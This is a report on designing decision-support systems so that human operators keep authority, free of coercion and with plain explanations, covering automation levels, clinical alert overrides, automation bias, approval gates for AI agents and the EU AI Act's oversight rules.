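# Operator authority and non-coercion in decision-support systems for high-consequence settings

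## What it means for a system to advise rather than compel

A decision-support system informs, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to check prescriptions, airlines to warn pilots of collisions, armies to classify targets, and courts and welfare agencies to score risk. Assistants built on large language models now do similar work in many other trades. Makers of these tools commonly promise that the person stays in charge, which can mean that the person has the right to refuse the advice or that they use that right independently. A design can guarantee the right to refuse, but not that the person will use it independently.

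A hospital doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who already takes another, and both drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram (ECG). If the interval grows too long, it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. A warning appears on the prescribing screen, but the doctor has already arranged a follow-up ECG, so she chooses "will monitor as recommended" from a list of reasons and signs the order. Doctors routinely override warnings in this way. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, includes that phrase among the coded reasons prescribers pick. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode warnings about pairs of QT-lengthening drugs because a follow-up ECG was already in place or the patient's interval was normal.

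The doctor is the operator, the person who receives the system's advice and answers for the decision. Some AI companies use "operator" for the business that deploys a model, but this report does not. Her rejection of the warning is an override. The ward is a high-consequence setting, one where a wrong decision can deprive someone of life, health or liberty and is hard to undo. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists driving, flying, healthcare, power systems and military operations among the uses of AI that directly affect safety. Decisions about bail or child protection have comparable stakes.

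A design invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach, so a single counterexample disproves it. For example, a ledger's debits and credits must balance after every transaction. If the prescribing software has the invariant that a doctor can always proceed past a warning, she must be able to do so at three in the morning with the pharmacy closed, on her fortieth warning of the shift, and when the software rates the danger as extreme.

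### The three invariants

A system advises rather than compels if it satisfies three such properties:

1. Operator authority: no consequential action takes effect without the operator's decision, and the operator can reject any recommendation.
2. Non-coercion: the system does not force, threaten, penalise, time out or trick the operator into accepting.
3. Plain-language explanation: each recommendation comes with a statement of its grounds and limits that the operator can understand and check without technical training in the model.

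This three-part statement is the reference's own working definition, not a quotation from a standard or a statute.

The three sentences call for different tests. An engineer can test operator authority by tracing every software path that ends in an action and checking whether any bypasses the operator. Most of non-coercion can be inspected in the same way, since timers, locks and penalties are visible in the design. Trickery is harder to rule out, because whether a screen misleads depends on how people interpret it. Testing explanation requires a trial with real operators to see whether a doctor can restate the reasons for the warning and find the mistake when those reasons are wrong.

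HFES asks for something close to this third invariant. Under its statement, a system should give the reasons for each recommendation in a form that suits the user. As a separate requirement, it should display its confidence and the reliability of the data behind it. In the QT case, "severe interaction" would meet neither requirement. An adequate explanation would name the effect the two drugs share and, if true, add that the rule does not consider the patient's latest ECG. The doctor could then see at once why her own information might justify an override.

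The older engineering term "human-centred automation" is too loose to test, though it seems to cover the same ground. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos, 1999) reproduces a list by the engineer Thomas Sheridan of ten things people have meant by it. One is keeping the human operator as the final authority over the automation. Another is engineering the automation to reduce human error and minimise variation in people's responses, and a designer pursuing that aim would have a motive to discourage overrides.

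### Levels and stages of automation

The usual yardstick for how far a machine can go before the first invariant breaks is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scale its familiar wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The right-hand column below applies the authority invariant to each level.

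| Level | The computer ... | Operator authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions | holds |
| 2 | offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | holds |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | holds |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | holds |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | holds |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | fails |
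| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | fails |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | fails |
| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | fails |
| 10 | decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | fails |

The break comes between levels 5 and 6, which engineers call management by consent and management by exception. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with a proposal and a button, but if the operator does not respond, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system carries out the action when the time limit expires. An attentive operator at level 6 can still reject the proposal before then, so the second half of the authority sentence holds for a few seconds or minutes. The first half does not, because a consequential action can take effect without anybody having decided on it. The time limit also breaches non-coercion.

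Level 6 may still be the right design for dangers that arrive faster than a person can answer a prompt. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke accept in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that high automation with little human involvement may be beneficial when time is short. But a level 6 system is no longer purely advisory, and its makers should not describe it that way.

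The scale mostly ranks who makes the final decision, but a tool can leave that decision to a person while settling nearly everything before it. For that reason, the 2000 paper also divided work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The software in the QT case gathers and analyses information automatically, by matching the order against the patient's drug list and a table of interactions, and leaves the choice to the doctor. She can overrule any warning it shows her, but she can't consider one that a filter removed, and she may never learn that the filter exists.

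Menus are the clearest case. The review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies in which hospitals had removed the option to order a certain test from the ordering system or from the clinician's list of preferred tests. These removals, which the review calls "restriction of choice", led to fewer laboratory tests. Read literally, the authority invariant still holds, because the clinician signs every order and there is no recommendation to reject, but the tool limits what she can choose. Checking a system for operator authority therefore means examining the first two stages as well as the third, including whether the operator can reach the options and facts that the system leaves out.

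### Force, penalty, default, persuasion and information

Assessing non-coercion requires finer distinctions than the ten levels offer, because systems at the same level can pressure the operator in quite different ways. Most of these forms of pressure are found in prescribing software.

Force removes the possibility of refusing. In hospitals it usually takes the form of a hard stop, a block that the user cannot pass alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that prevent a dangerous order outright and others that release it only after a significant step, such as a call to a pharmacist. A soft stop is a warning that the user can pass, typically by acknowledging it. The doctor in the QT case received a soft stop. A hard stop that requires a call to a pharmacist keeps a human in charge of the order, but that human is no longer the operator,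 so the authority invariant still fails.

The labels do not have fixed meanings. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study based on interviews with prescribers and administrators, uses "hard-stop" for an alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. If any response is accepted, that is a soft stop by the definition above. Readers therefore can't tell whether a hospital's doctors can refuse just from its statement that it uses hard stops.

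A penalty leaves refusal possible but attaches a burden to it. The burden can be trivial. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied an alert system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that required a password for overrides. Whether a password counts as a penalty is debatable. If it takes a few keystrokes and establishes who made a risky decision, it seems more like a signature. Requiring it for every minor warning, when acceptance takes a single click, begins to penalise refusal, and a manager who scored doctors by their override counts would clearly be penalising them. A workable test is whether the burden serves some purpose other than making refusal rarer.

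A default takes effect when the user does nothing. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, some record systems there came with a pre-filled quantity, typically equivalent to 3, 5 or 7 days' supply. The prescriber can type another number, but if she leaves the field alone, the system's number stands. This resembles the silence at level 6, except that no prescription goes out until she signs it. A default is compatible with all three invariants as long as she can see it and can change it as easily as keep it.

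A system that persuades gives the operator a conclusion and argues for it. Holmberg and colleagues call the common pattern "recommend and defend", in which the system makes a recommendation and then justifies it. They contrast this with designs that lay out the evidence for and against several hypotheses and recommend nothing. Tone can also matter. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite earlier work in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant people, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. Honest persuasion is compatible with non-coercion, but persuasion becomes trickery when the wording overstates the system's certainty or the explanation leaves out a known weakness to secure agreement.

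At the mild end, information changes what the operator knows without recommending any action. The system in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* comes close to this, because its messages appear under the prescription line as the doctor types, without blocking the screen or halting the work. But the messages still contain a recommendation, since they are coloured by seriousness, from blue through orange to red, and disappear once the doctor revises the order as recommended. Pure information is rare in practice because somebody has to choose what to show and how prominently. HFES also warns that people anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for facts that agree or disagree with it.

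### Formal and effective authority

A system could satisfy all three invariants and still, in practice, decide every case. Economists have explained how this happens with bosses and subordinates. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, here called "effective authority". A boss who can always overrule her subordinate will still refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

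In their model the two face several projects that look alike at first, some of them very bad. By spending effort, the principal learns what each project is worth with probability E; the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

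EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. When she is uninformed she accepts the proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could land on a disaster. The authors call this rubber-stamping, and in the model it is the rational thing to do.

With the operator as principal and the decision-support system as subordinate, the system has effective authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. If the operator investigates for herself one time in five and the system always has a recommendation, the system's output determines four cases in five, although she holds formal authority over all of them. Differentiating the payoff formula with respect to E, before subtracting the effort of checking, gives the marginal value of checking, B(1 − eα). This is half of B when eα is 0.5 and a twentieth of B when eα is 0.95. The operator therefore has less reason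 to check a better adviser, through no lapse of her own.

The analogy is limited because much of the paper concerns how to motivate a subordinate who has private benefits and career hopes, and software has neither. A tool can still serve aims other than the operator's, for instance if a hospital tunes it to reduce spending, and α can represent that gap. The most transferable part of the paper is its list of conditions under which a person with formal authority loses effective authority. These include overload and urgent decisions, both of which are common on a busy ward.

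### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Operators can lose authority through rational rubber-stamping, but psychologists have mostly studied another route, automation bias. This is the tendency to substitute automated advice for one's own checking and judgment. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the standard definition to a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

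Over-reliance on automated advice produces two kinds of mistake. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a commission error as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or in spite of contrary indications. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A doctor who cancels a needed drug because of a false warning makes a commission error. If she instead misses a drug interaction because she assumed that no warning meant no interaction, she makes an omission error, and her right to override the system doesn't help because it gave her no advice to override.

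Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Explanations that show her more evidence might correct the weak form but not the strong one. They count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the advice was available and the error did not stem from an unreasonable workload. On this account, an analyst with seconds per case may not be biased, but he has still lost effective authority, and whoever set the pace is at fault.

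People also underuse automation, rejecting it when it would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse and contrast it with misuse, or over-reliance. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, since an operator who trusts a tool may still lack the time to use it. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of independent judgment, because operators may have stopped reading the system's advice.

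The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures this by comparing the user's answers before and after the advice. If the user starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If the user starts out wrong and the advice is right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. This method requires a record of the user's first answer, which ordinary software seldom keeps.

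Some researchers ask only whether the person with the tool does better than the person alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this approach from measuring over-reliance and underuse directly. Joint accuracy matters a great deal to the patient, but researchers cannot tell from it whether anyone exercised judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that if a system is accurate enough, users who accept everything it suggests will perform well even though they are merely complying.

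## How authority, non-coercion and explanation are built into a system

### Separating advice from action

Operator authority is the easiest of the three invariants to build, because a designer can enforce it by choosing which component can act. The component that produces recommendations cannot change anything, and another component, under the operator's control, carries out the ones she accepts. HL7's *CDS Hooks* follows this pattern. It is a standard through which a hospital's record system requests advice from outside services, for instance when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order. The service returns "cards", which may suggest deleting or creating an order and include the data needed to do so, but the record system makes the change after the doctor accepts.

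The separation has a gap, because a service may return not only cards but also what HL7 calls "systemActions", which the record system can apply without asking the user. HL7's example is an update to an MRI order. A hospital that wants operators to have authority in every case has to disable these actions or limit them to clerical changes. An inspector should also check the access token that the record system sends with a request. The token in HL7's example permits only reading, but a service with permission to write could alter the record without sending any card.

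The separation matters more for AI agents, because the same program that gives advice can often run commands and send messages. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a gate between the language model and the outside world. The model can only send requests to the gate, which by default requires a person's approval for anything irreversible. The operator can loosen this for a "skill", a reusable package of instructions, by letting the gate automatically approve any action the skill has declared. Nobody then decides on each action, so the authority invariant holds only if a standing permission counts as the operator's decision.

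*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an assistant for scientific computing that researchers already use. At the "assist" level, the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies. Above that level, it may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must still ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where it might change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

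An engineer can verify all of this by inspection. A model checker automates the search for paths that bypass the operator by going through every state of a model of the software and printing any such path. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews such methods, and *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) applies them to the safety requirements for medical devices. The proof covers only the model, so somebody still has to check that the model matches the installed software.

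A proof also doesn't cover how people interpret the screen. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) discusses a portable syringe pump that displays "Check Syringe" above "Loaded Correctly" once a nurse has seated the syringe properly. A beginner could read "Check Syringe" as an instruction. Verification can establish that the message appears in the right state, but finding the misreading would require watching nurses use the pump.

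### Approval, silence and refusal

Requiring explicit approval corresponds to level 5 on the scale of automation, so the system never treats silence as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies' AI agents, lets an action continue if it is approved, ends it if it is rejected, and either ends it or leaves it on hold if the request times out. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) likewise recommends denying an action when the request for approval times out.

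Other designers are more permissive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proceeding "with safe default" among the acceptable responses to a time-out. It also has a middle tier (level 7) in which the agent acts, notifies the user and offers a way to undo the action. The guide puts sending an email in this tier, although a sent email cannot always be undone.

The action that runs must also be the one the operator approved. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores the full request, including its parameters and risk assessment, and suspends it. After approval, the system resumes from the stored copy, so if the approver agreed to a payment of 100 dollars, the agent can't raise it to 1,000 before it runs. If the approver rejects the request, the agent receives the rejection and the reasons for it. Inspectors can test both properties by submitting requests and letting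 some expire.

A gate that passes these tests may still fail in use. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts approve by reflex. It recommends using rules to block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that only the rest go to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests automating any type of action that users always approve. But users may approve every request because the actions are safe or because they have stopped reading the prompts, and a log would look the same in both cases. To find out which, a researcher would have to watch users or include some requests that they should refuse.

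Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. An inspector can compare the clicks, typed fields and waiting time each requires. HL7 lets record systems accept an override without a reason, which keeps refusal easy. Bundling actions can make refusal harder in a less obvious way. Under HL7's rules, a doctor who selects a suggestion selects every action in it. If she wants only one of two proposed changes, she must refuse both and enter the one she wants by hand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some AI agents also batch related operations into a single decision to reduce the number of prompts. Batching saves effort for an operator who agrees with the whole batch but can add effort for anyone else.

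Defaults can influence a choice even when every option takes the same number of clicks. HL7 allows a service to mark suggestions as recommended, and the record system may then highlight or pre-select them. A neutral screen would start with nothing selected and list the options in an order that doesn't depend on which one the system recommends. Inspecting a screen is enough to find out what it pre-selects, but researchers can determine how strongly pre-selection influences people only by comparing choices under different defaults.

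### Override reasons and logs

Asking users why they override an alert can produce useful information. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings, each time picking a reason from a menu. The most common reasons described what the doctor would do next: "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283), "will review chart" (188) and "will discuss with patient" (179). The only fixed reason that expressed disagreement with the advice was "will order different dose", which users chose 11 times. In free-text comments, some users disagreed with the advice or reported that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. These comments held the information most useful for correcting the alert, and a menu without a comment box would not have collected it.

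*Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise override comments, which take time to read. Some alert faults have nothing to do with medical judgment. For example, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert about unverified home medications that fired when physicians opened the checking process before the pharmacists had done their part. Physicians should not have had to justify overriding that alert.

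The same record can also be used to punish. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or being prosecuted. The software doesn't stop them from prescribing. The coercion comes from the institutions that use its output, so an inspector who examined only the screens and code would miss it. Reading the hospital's and regulator's policies would help, but only the doctors can report whether they fear the consequences.

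Chirgwin's *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats this fear as part of the design. Her "Human Authority Index" rates a workplace on whether decision roles are clear, whether people can sustain the mental load, and whether they feel safe to intervene. In her example of a well-designed mine control room, managers tell operators explicitly that they will not be blamed for intervening in good faith. The example is invented, and nobody has yet validated the index. Still, it seems right to use surveys as well as documents, because a no-blame policy protects authority only if operators believe it.

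Logs make it possible to check many of the other mechanisms, though they record less than they appear to. Under HL7's standard, feedback on a card contains the card's identifier, the outcome ("accepted" or "overridden") and the time. If the doctor ignores the card, the record system sends nothing, partly because she may return to it later. Suppose a service sends 100 cards, and doctors accept 20, override 20 and ignore 60. Its developers would calculate an acceptance rate of 50% from the feedback alone, when the true figure is 20%.

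A complete log records the steps of a decision but not the reasoning behind them. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose an audit trail that links every step to the person or AI agent responsible and to the version of the rules in force. They accept that an AI system's written justification may not reflect what produced its output, so their trail establishes only what process was followed. Similarly, an inspector can verify that the log is complete and cannot be altered, but not that the person who clicked "approve" had thought about the case.

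### Basis, uncertainty and limits

A card under HL7's standard must include the source of its guidance and a summary of fewer than 140 characters. Further detail is optional, and for non-urgent cards the record system may hide it behind a link. The card also has an urgency field with the values "info", "warning" and "critical" (formerly "hard-stop"). The card has no field for uncertainty, so a service can mark it as critical even if the rule behind it is wrong for most patients. A developer who wants to state the odds has to write them into the free text.

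Adding a confidence figure would not be enough, because the figure may be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues note that tiny changes to an input can make an AI system give wildly incorrect answers with high confidence. They propose warnings that don't depend on the system's own confidence estimate. One would alert the user when a case is unlike the system's training data. Another would flag a known blind spot. For example, NarxCare counts painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a supporting program could highlight prescriptions from vets.

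Operators may care more about such blind spots than about how the model works internally. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a tool for choosing an emergency airport. Seventeen of them wondered exactly what the tool took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach.

Developers need several kinds of evidence to check these statements. They can inspect the screen to see whether the basis and limits appear. To check the uncertainty, they need a record of outcomes, which should show that about 90% of the recommendations labelled 90% certain were right. Only a trial with operators can show whether they understand the statements.

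### Alternatives to a single recommendation

All these mechanisms govern how an operator accepts or refuses a conclusion the system has already reached. Some designers prefer systems that don't give the operator a conclusion at all. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) set out an early version of this view for nuclear reactors and similar plants in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*. They treat control-room decisions as shared among the designer, the operator and the computer, because the designer's earlier choices are built into the software and the operators' training.

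Where a danger develops too fast for people to respond, designers can automate the protection and leave operators to keep the plant running within its limits. Designers can also analyse typical accidents in advance and write instructions, so that operators diagnose the problem and look up the response. Rasmussen and Goodstein think treating these instructions as orders is unreliable, because real events vary more than the designers' categories and the equipment available depends on the state of repairs. They warn that advice computed in advance risks "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

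Rasmussen and Goodstein would have the computer give operators the designer's models of the plant. It would check sensor readings against each other, calculate mass and energy balances, and show where the plant departs from its intended state, while the operators set priorities. Rasmussen and Goodstein call this information neutral, unlike messages ranging from advice to direct orders, whose form implicitly allocates authority. Operators would also learn the reasons behind the design. Someone thinking of overruling a safety interlock needs to know why it is there, and according to Rasmussen and Goodstein, that knowledge seldom reaches the control room.

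In a critiquing system, the operator proposes a decision and the system then comments on it. This reverses the usual order, so she has to form a view before she sees the system's comments. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the best answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster in a poll at one of Miller's talks, but this is weak evidence of what they would choose on a busy shift.

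Miller calls the general approach "evaluative AI". His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that may belong to any of seven categories. The tool highlights three as plausible and lets the doctor explore each. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

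The tool gives no single recommendation, so the doctor can't simply accept one. She can still trust the filter too much, and if the true diagnosis is among the four categories that the tool plays down, the evidence for the other three won't help her. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore, which excludes most of the warnings a prescriber sees in a day.

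Zhang and colleagues tried to ease time pressure in emergencies by giving pilots "continuous support" that starts during normal flight. It shows nearby airports in a table and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. In an emergency, the pilot selects its type and the highlights adjust, because a crosswind that was harmless before may matter after an engine failure. This version never recommends an airport. A pilot who has been following the table can reason forward from what she already knows, whereas a recommendation that appears only in the emergency makes her work backwards from an answer. The highlights can still influence pilots, and in the researchers' tests some found red hard to ignore even when they considered the problem minor.

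Lehle and Kaesmayr let the AI make proposals but specify "non-delegable junctures", points at which a person must decide. Their field is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. People must define the domain knowledge, accept or reject each proposed category, and discuss the finished scheme with colleagues or the people studied. One AI agent helps develop the categories and a separate one applies them. The software won't start the second agent until there is a record of the human discussion.

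An inspector can verify that such a checkpoint blocks the process, but not that the discussion was good, and Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design on users. Their reasoning also applies less well outside their field. They hold that a step is non-delegable when human judgment defines what counts as doing it well, however capable the AI becomes. That is plausible for interpreting an interview but less so for diagnosing a tumour, because whether a tumour is malignant does not depend on human judgment.

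Buijsman and colleagues worry that an operator whose main job is to correct a system that rarely fails will get little practice and, over years of use, become less able to notice when it does fail. They would rather give the person and the machine independent tasks. In the breast-screening trial they cite, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans separately, and a flag from either led to further testing. The radiologist keeps her skills, and the machine can't anchor her judgment. But she can't reject the machine's flag, so the design protects her independence by giving up part of her authority. Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the tool. They also favour deliberately adding some friction to the interface to make users reflect, mainly so that their values don't drift towards those built into the system.

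### When overriding reduces errors

How much the right to refuse improves decisions depends on how well the operator picks her refusals. Take a task with two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer and rejecting a right one always gives the wrong answer. Of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are right. The operator rejects a share r of the wrong ones and a share q of the right ones. The number of errors is then

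100(1 − r) + 900q.

If she accepted everything, there would be 100 errors, so her overrides reduce errors only if 100r is greater than 900q, which means r must be more than 9q. At 99% accuracy, the formula becomes 10(1 − r) + 990q, and r must be more than 99q.

| Accuracy of advice | r | q | Errors with overrides | Errors if she accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 60 + 18 = 78 | 100 |
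| 90% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 60 + 45 = 105 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 6 + 19.8 = 25.8 | 10 |

With a 99% accurate system, an operator who catches 40% of the wrong recommendations does harm overall if she also rejects 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 recommendations, she would catch four of the ten wrong ones, so she would have to reject fewer than four of the 990 right ones, or about 0.4%, to do more good than harm. Whatever the system's accuracy, more than half of her overrides must be correct. General suspicion won't achieve that, because it leads her to reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. She needs a way to tell good advice from bad, such as a fact that the system lacks.

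Under the same formula, frequent overrides can be justified. If only 100 of 1,000 warnings are right, r needs to exceed only a ninth of q, and a doctor who dismisses most warnings may be doing well. The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold at 90% accuracy falls from 9q to q. The threshold rises when there are more than two options, because an operator who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

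### Control at design time

This arithmetic supports those who would not rely on an operator's last-minute override. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued for moving control to the design stage. He made the same case for civilian emergency services in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* (2026). In his view, high stakes are a reason to rely less on human override, because they tend to come with little time and poor information. The operator has no more information than the system and, under stress, can process less of it.

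Santoro's main example is a white van in a combat zone, after a vague report has linked such a van to a threat. Soldiers would judge it by its movements, its timing and its distance from known dangers. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition, which is a poor basis for killing someone. Any method of choosing targets must also balance missed threats against harm to innocent people. Santoro wants commanders to set that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on who is on duty. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing and step in then, but they would not be the main check on individual decisions.

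An operator may know facts that the system doesn't have, and the argument about cues doesn't account for them. The doctor who overrides the QT warning is acting on a follow-up ECG that the rule doesn't consider, not on intuition. A designer could add the ECG to the rule, but other facts would still be missing. Rasmussen and Goodstein drew the same conclusion about industrial plants, where the designer can't foresee every disturbance and so needs the operator as his "representative on site". They noted that even designers who automate a safety action usually ask operators to check that it works. But they also counted mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions among the major problems in predicting risk, which supports Santoro's position.

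Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. That is persuasive when both must choose immediately from the same information, but less so when the operator can wait or ask for help, because she may recognise that a case is strange even if she doesn't know the right answer. Santoro leaves operators the task of watching for signs of systemic failure, but Lehle and Kaesmayr cite decades of research in which people watched automation less closely as it became more reliable.

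Accountability is the other main objection. A commander who orders the bombing of a building that turns out to be a school can face consequences, but responsibility is harder to assign if a system selected the target. Santoro would extend responsibility to the engineers, buyers and commanders involved, using the distinctions that military law draws between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known failure would be more culpable than one who followed the rules in good faith. This could work for identifiable faults, but it is less satisfying when everybody followed the rules and the system still selected the school, since nobody in the chain decided to bomb that building.

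Santoro makes a strong case against using override as the main safeguard, but it doesn't show that operators should lose the right to refuse. An army could decide in advance how to balance the risk of killing innocent people against the risk of missing real threats, and still let a soldier veto a strike but not order one the system had advised against. Her vetoes would spare some innocent people and let some real threats go, and commanders could account for both when setting the balance. Where there is no time for a veto, as with some automatic protections in aircraft, the designers have made the decision, and the operator should not have to answer for it.

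## What laws and AI developers' rules require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to rely on a person who can overrule the machine, a safeguard that Santoro distrusts. The EU's AI Act requires the makers and buyers of risky systems to provide for human oversight. EU privacy law and US rules on clinical software instead exempt some decisions and products from regulation because a person is involved.

### The EU AI Act

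Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to take.

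Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and bring it to a safe halt. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to decide not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This comes close to operator authority but is weaker, because the requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", whereas an invariant allows no exceptions. The requirements also let overseers reverse an output after it has taken effect, so a level 6 system, which acts unless somebody vetoes it in time, could comply.

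The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty will be hard to enforce and object that it falls mainly on providers, although the bias can arise from the setting in which people work. A provider might comply by putting a clear warning in the manual, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications to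 process could remember the warning and still accept every score. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people use AI.

The deployer's main duty under Article 26 is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

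Neither article expressly forbids a manager from penalising staff for overriding the software, though an employee who expects punishment arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Article 5 bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A pre-ticked option would rarely meet that test.

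The Act gives the clearest right to an explanation to the person affected by the decision. Under Article 86, someone refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The loan officer has no matching right to reasons for each recommendation and must rely on the provider's general instructions and interpretation tools.

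The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus also softened a separate training duty, so companies must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

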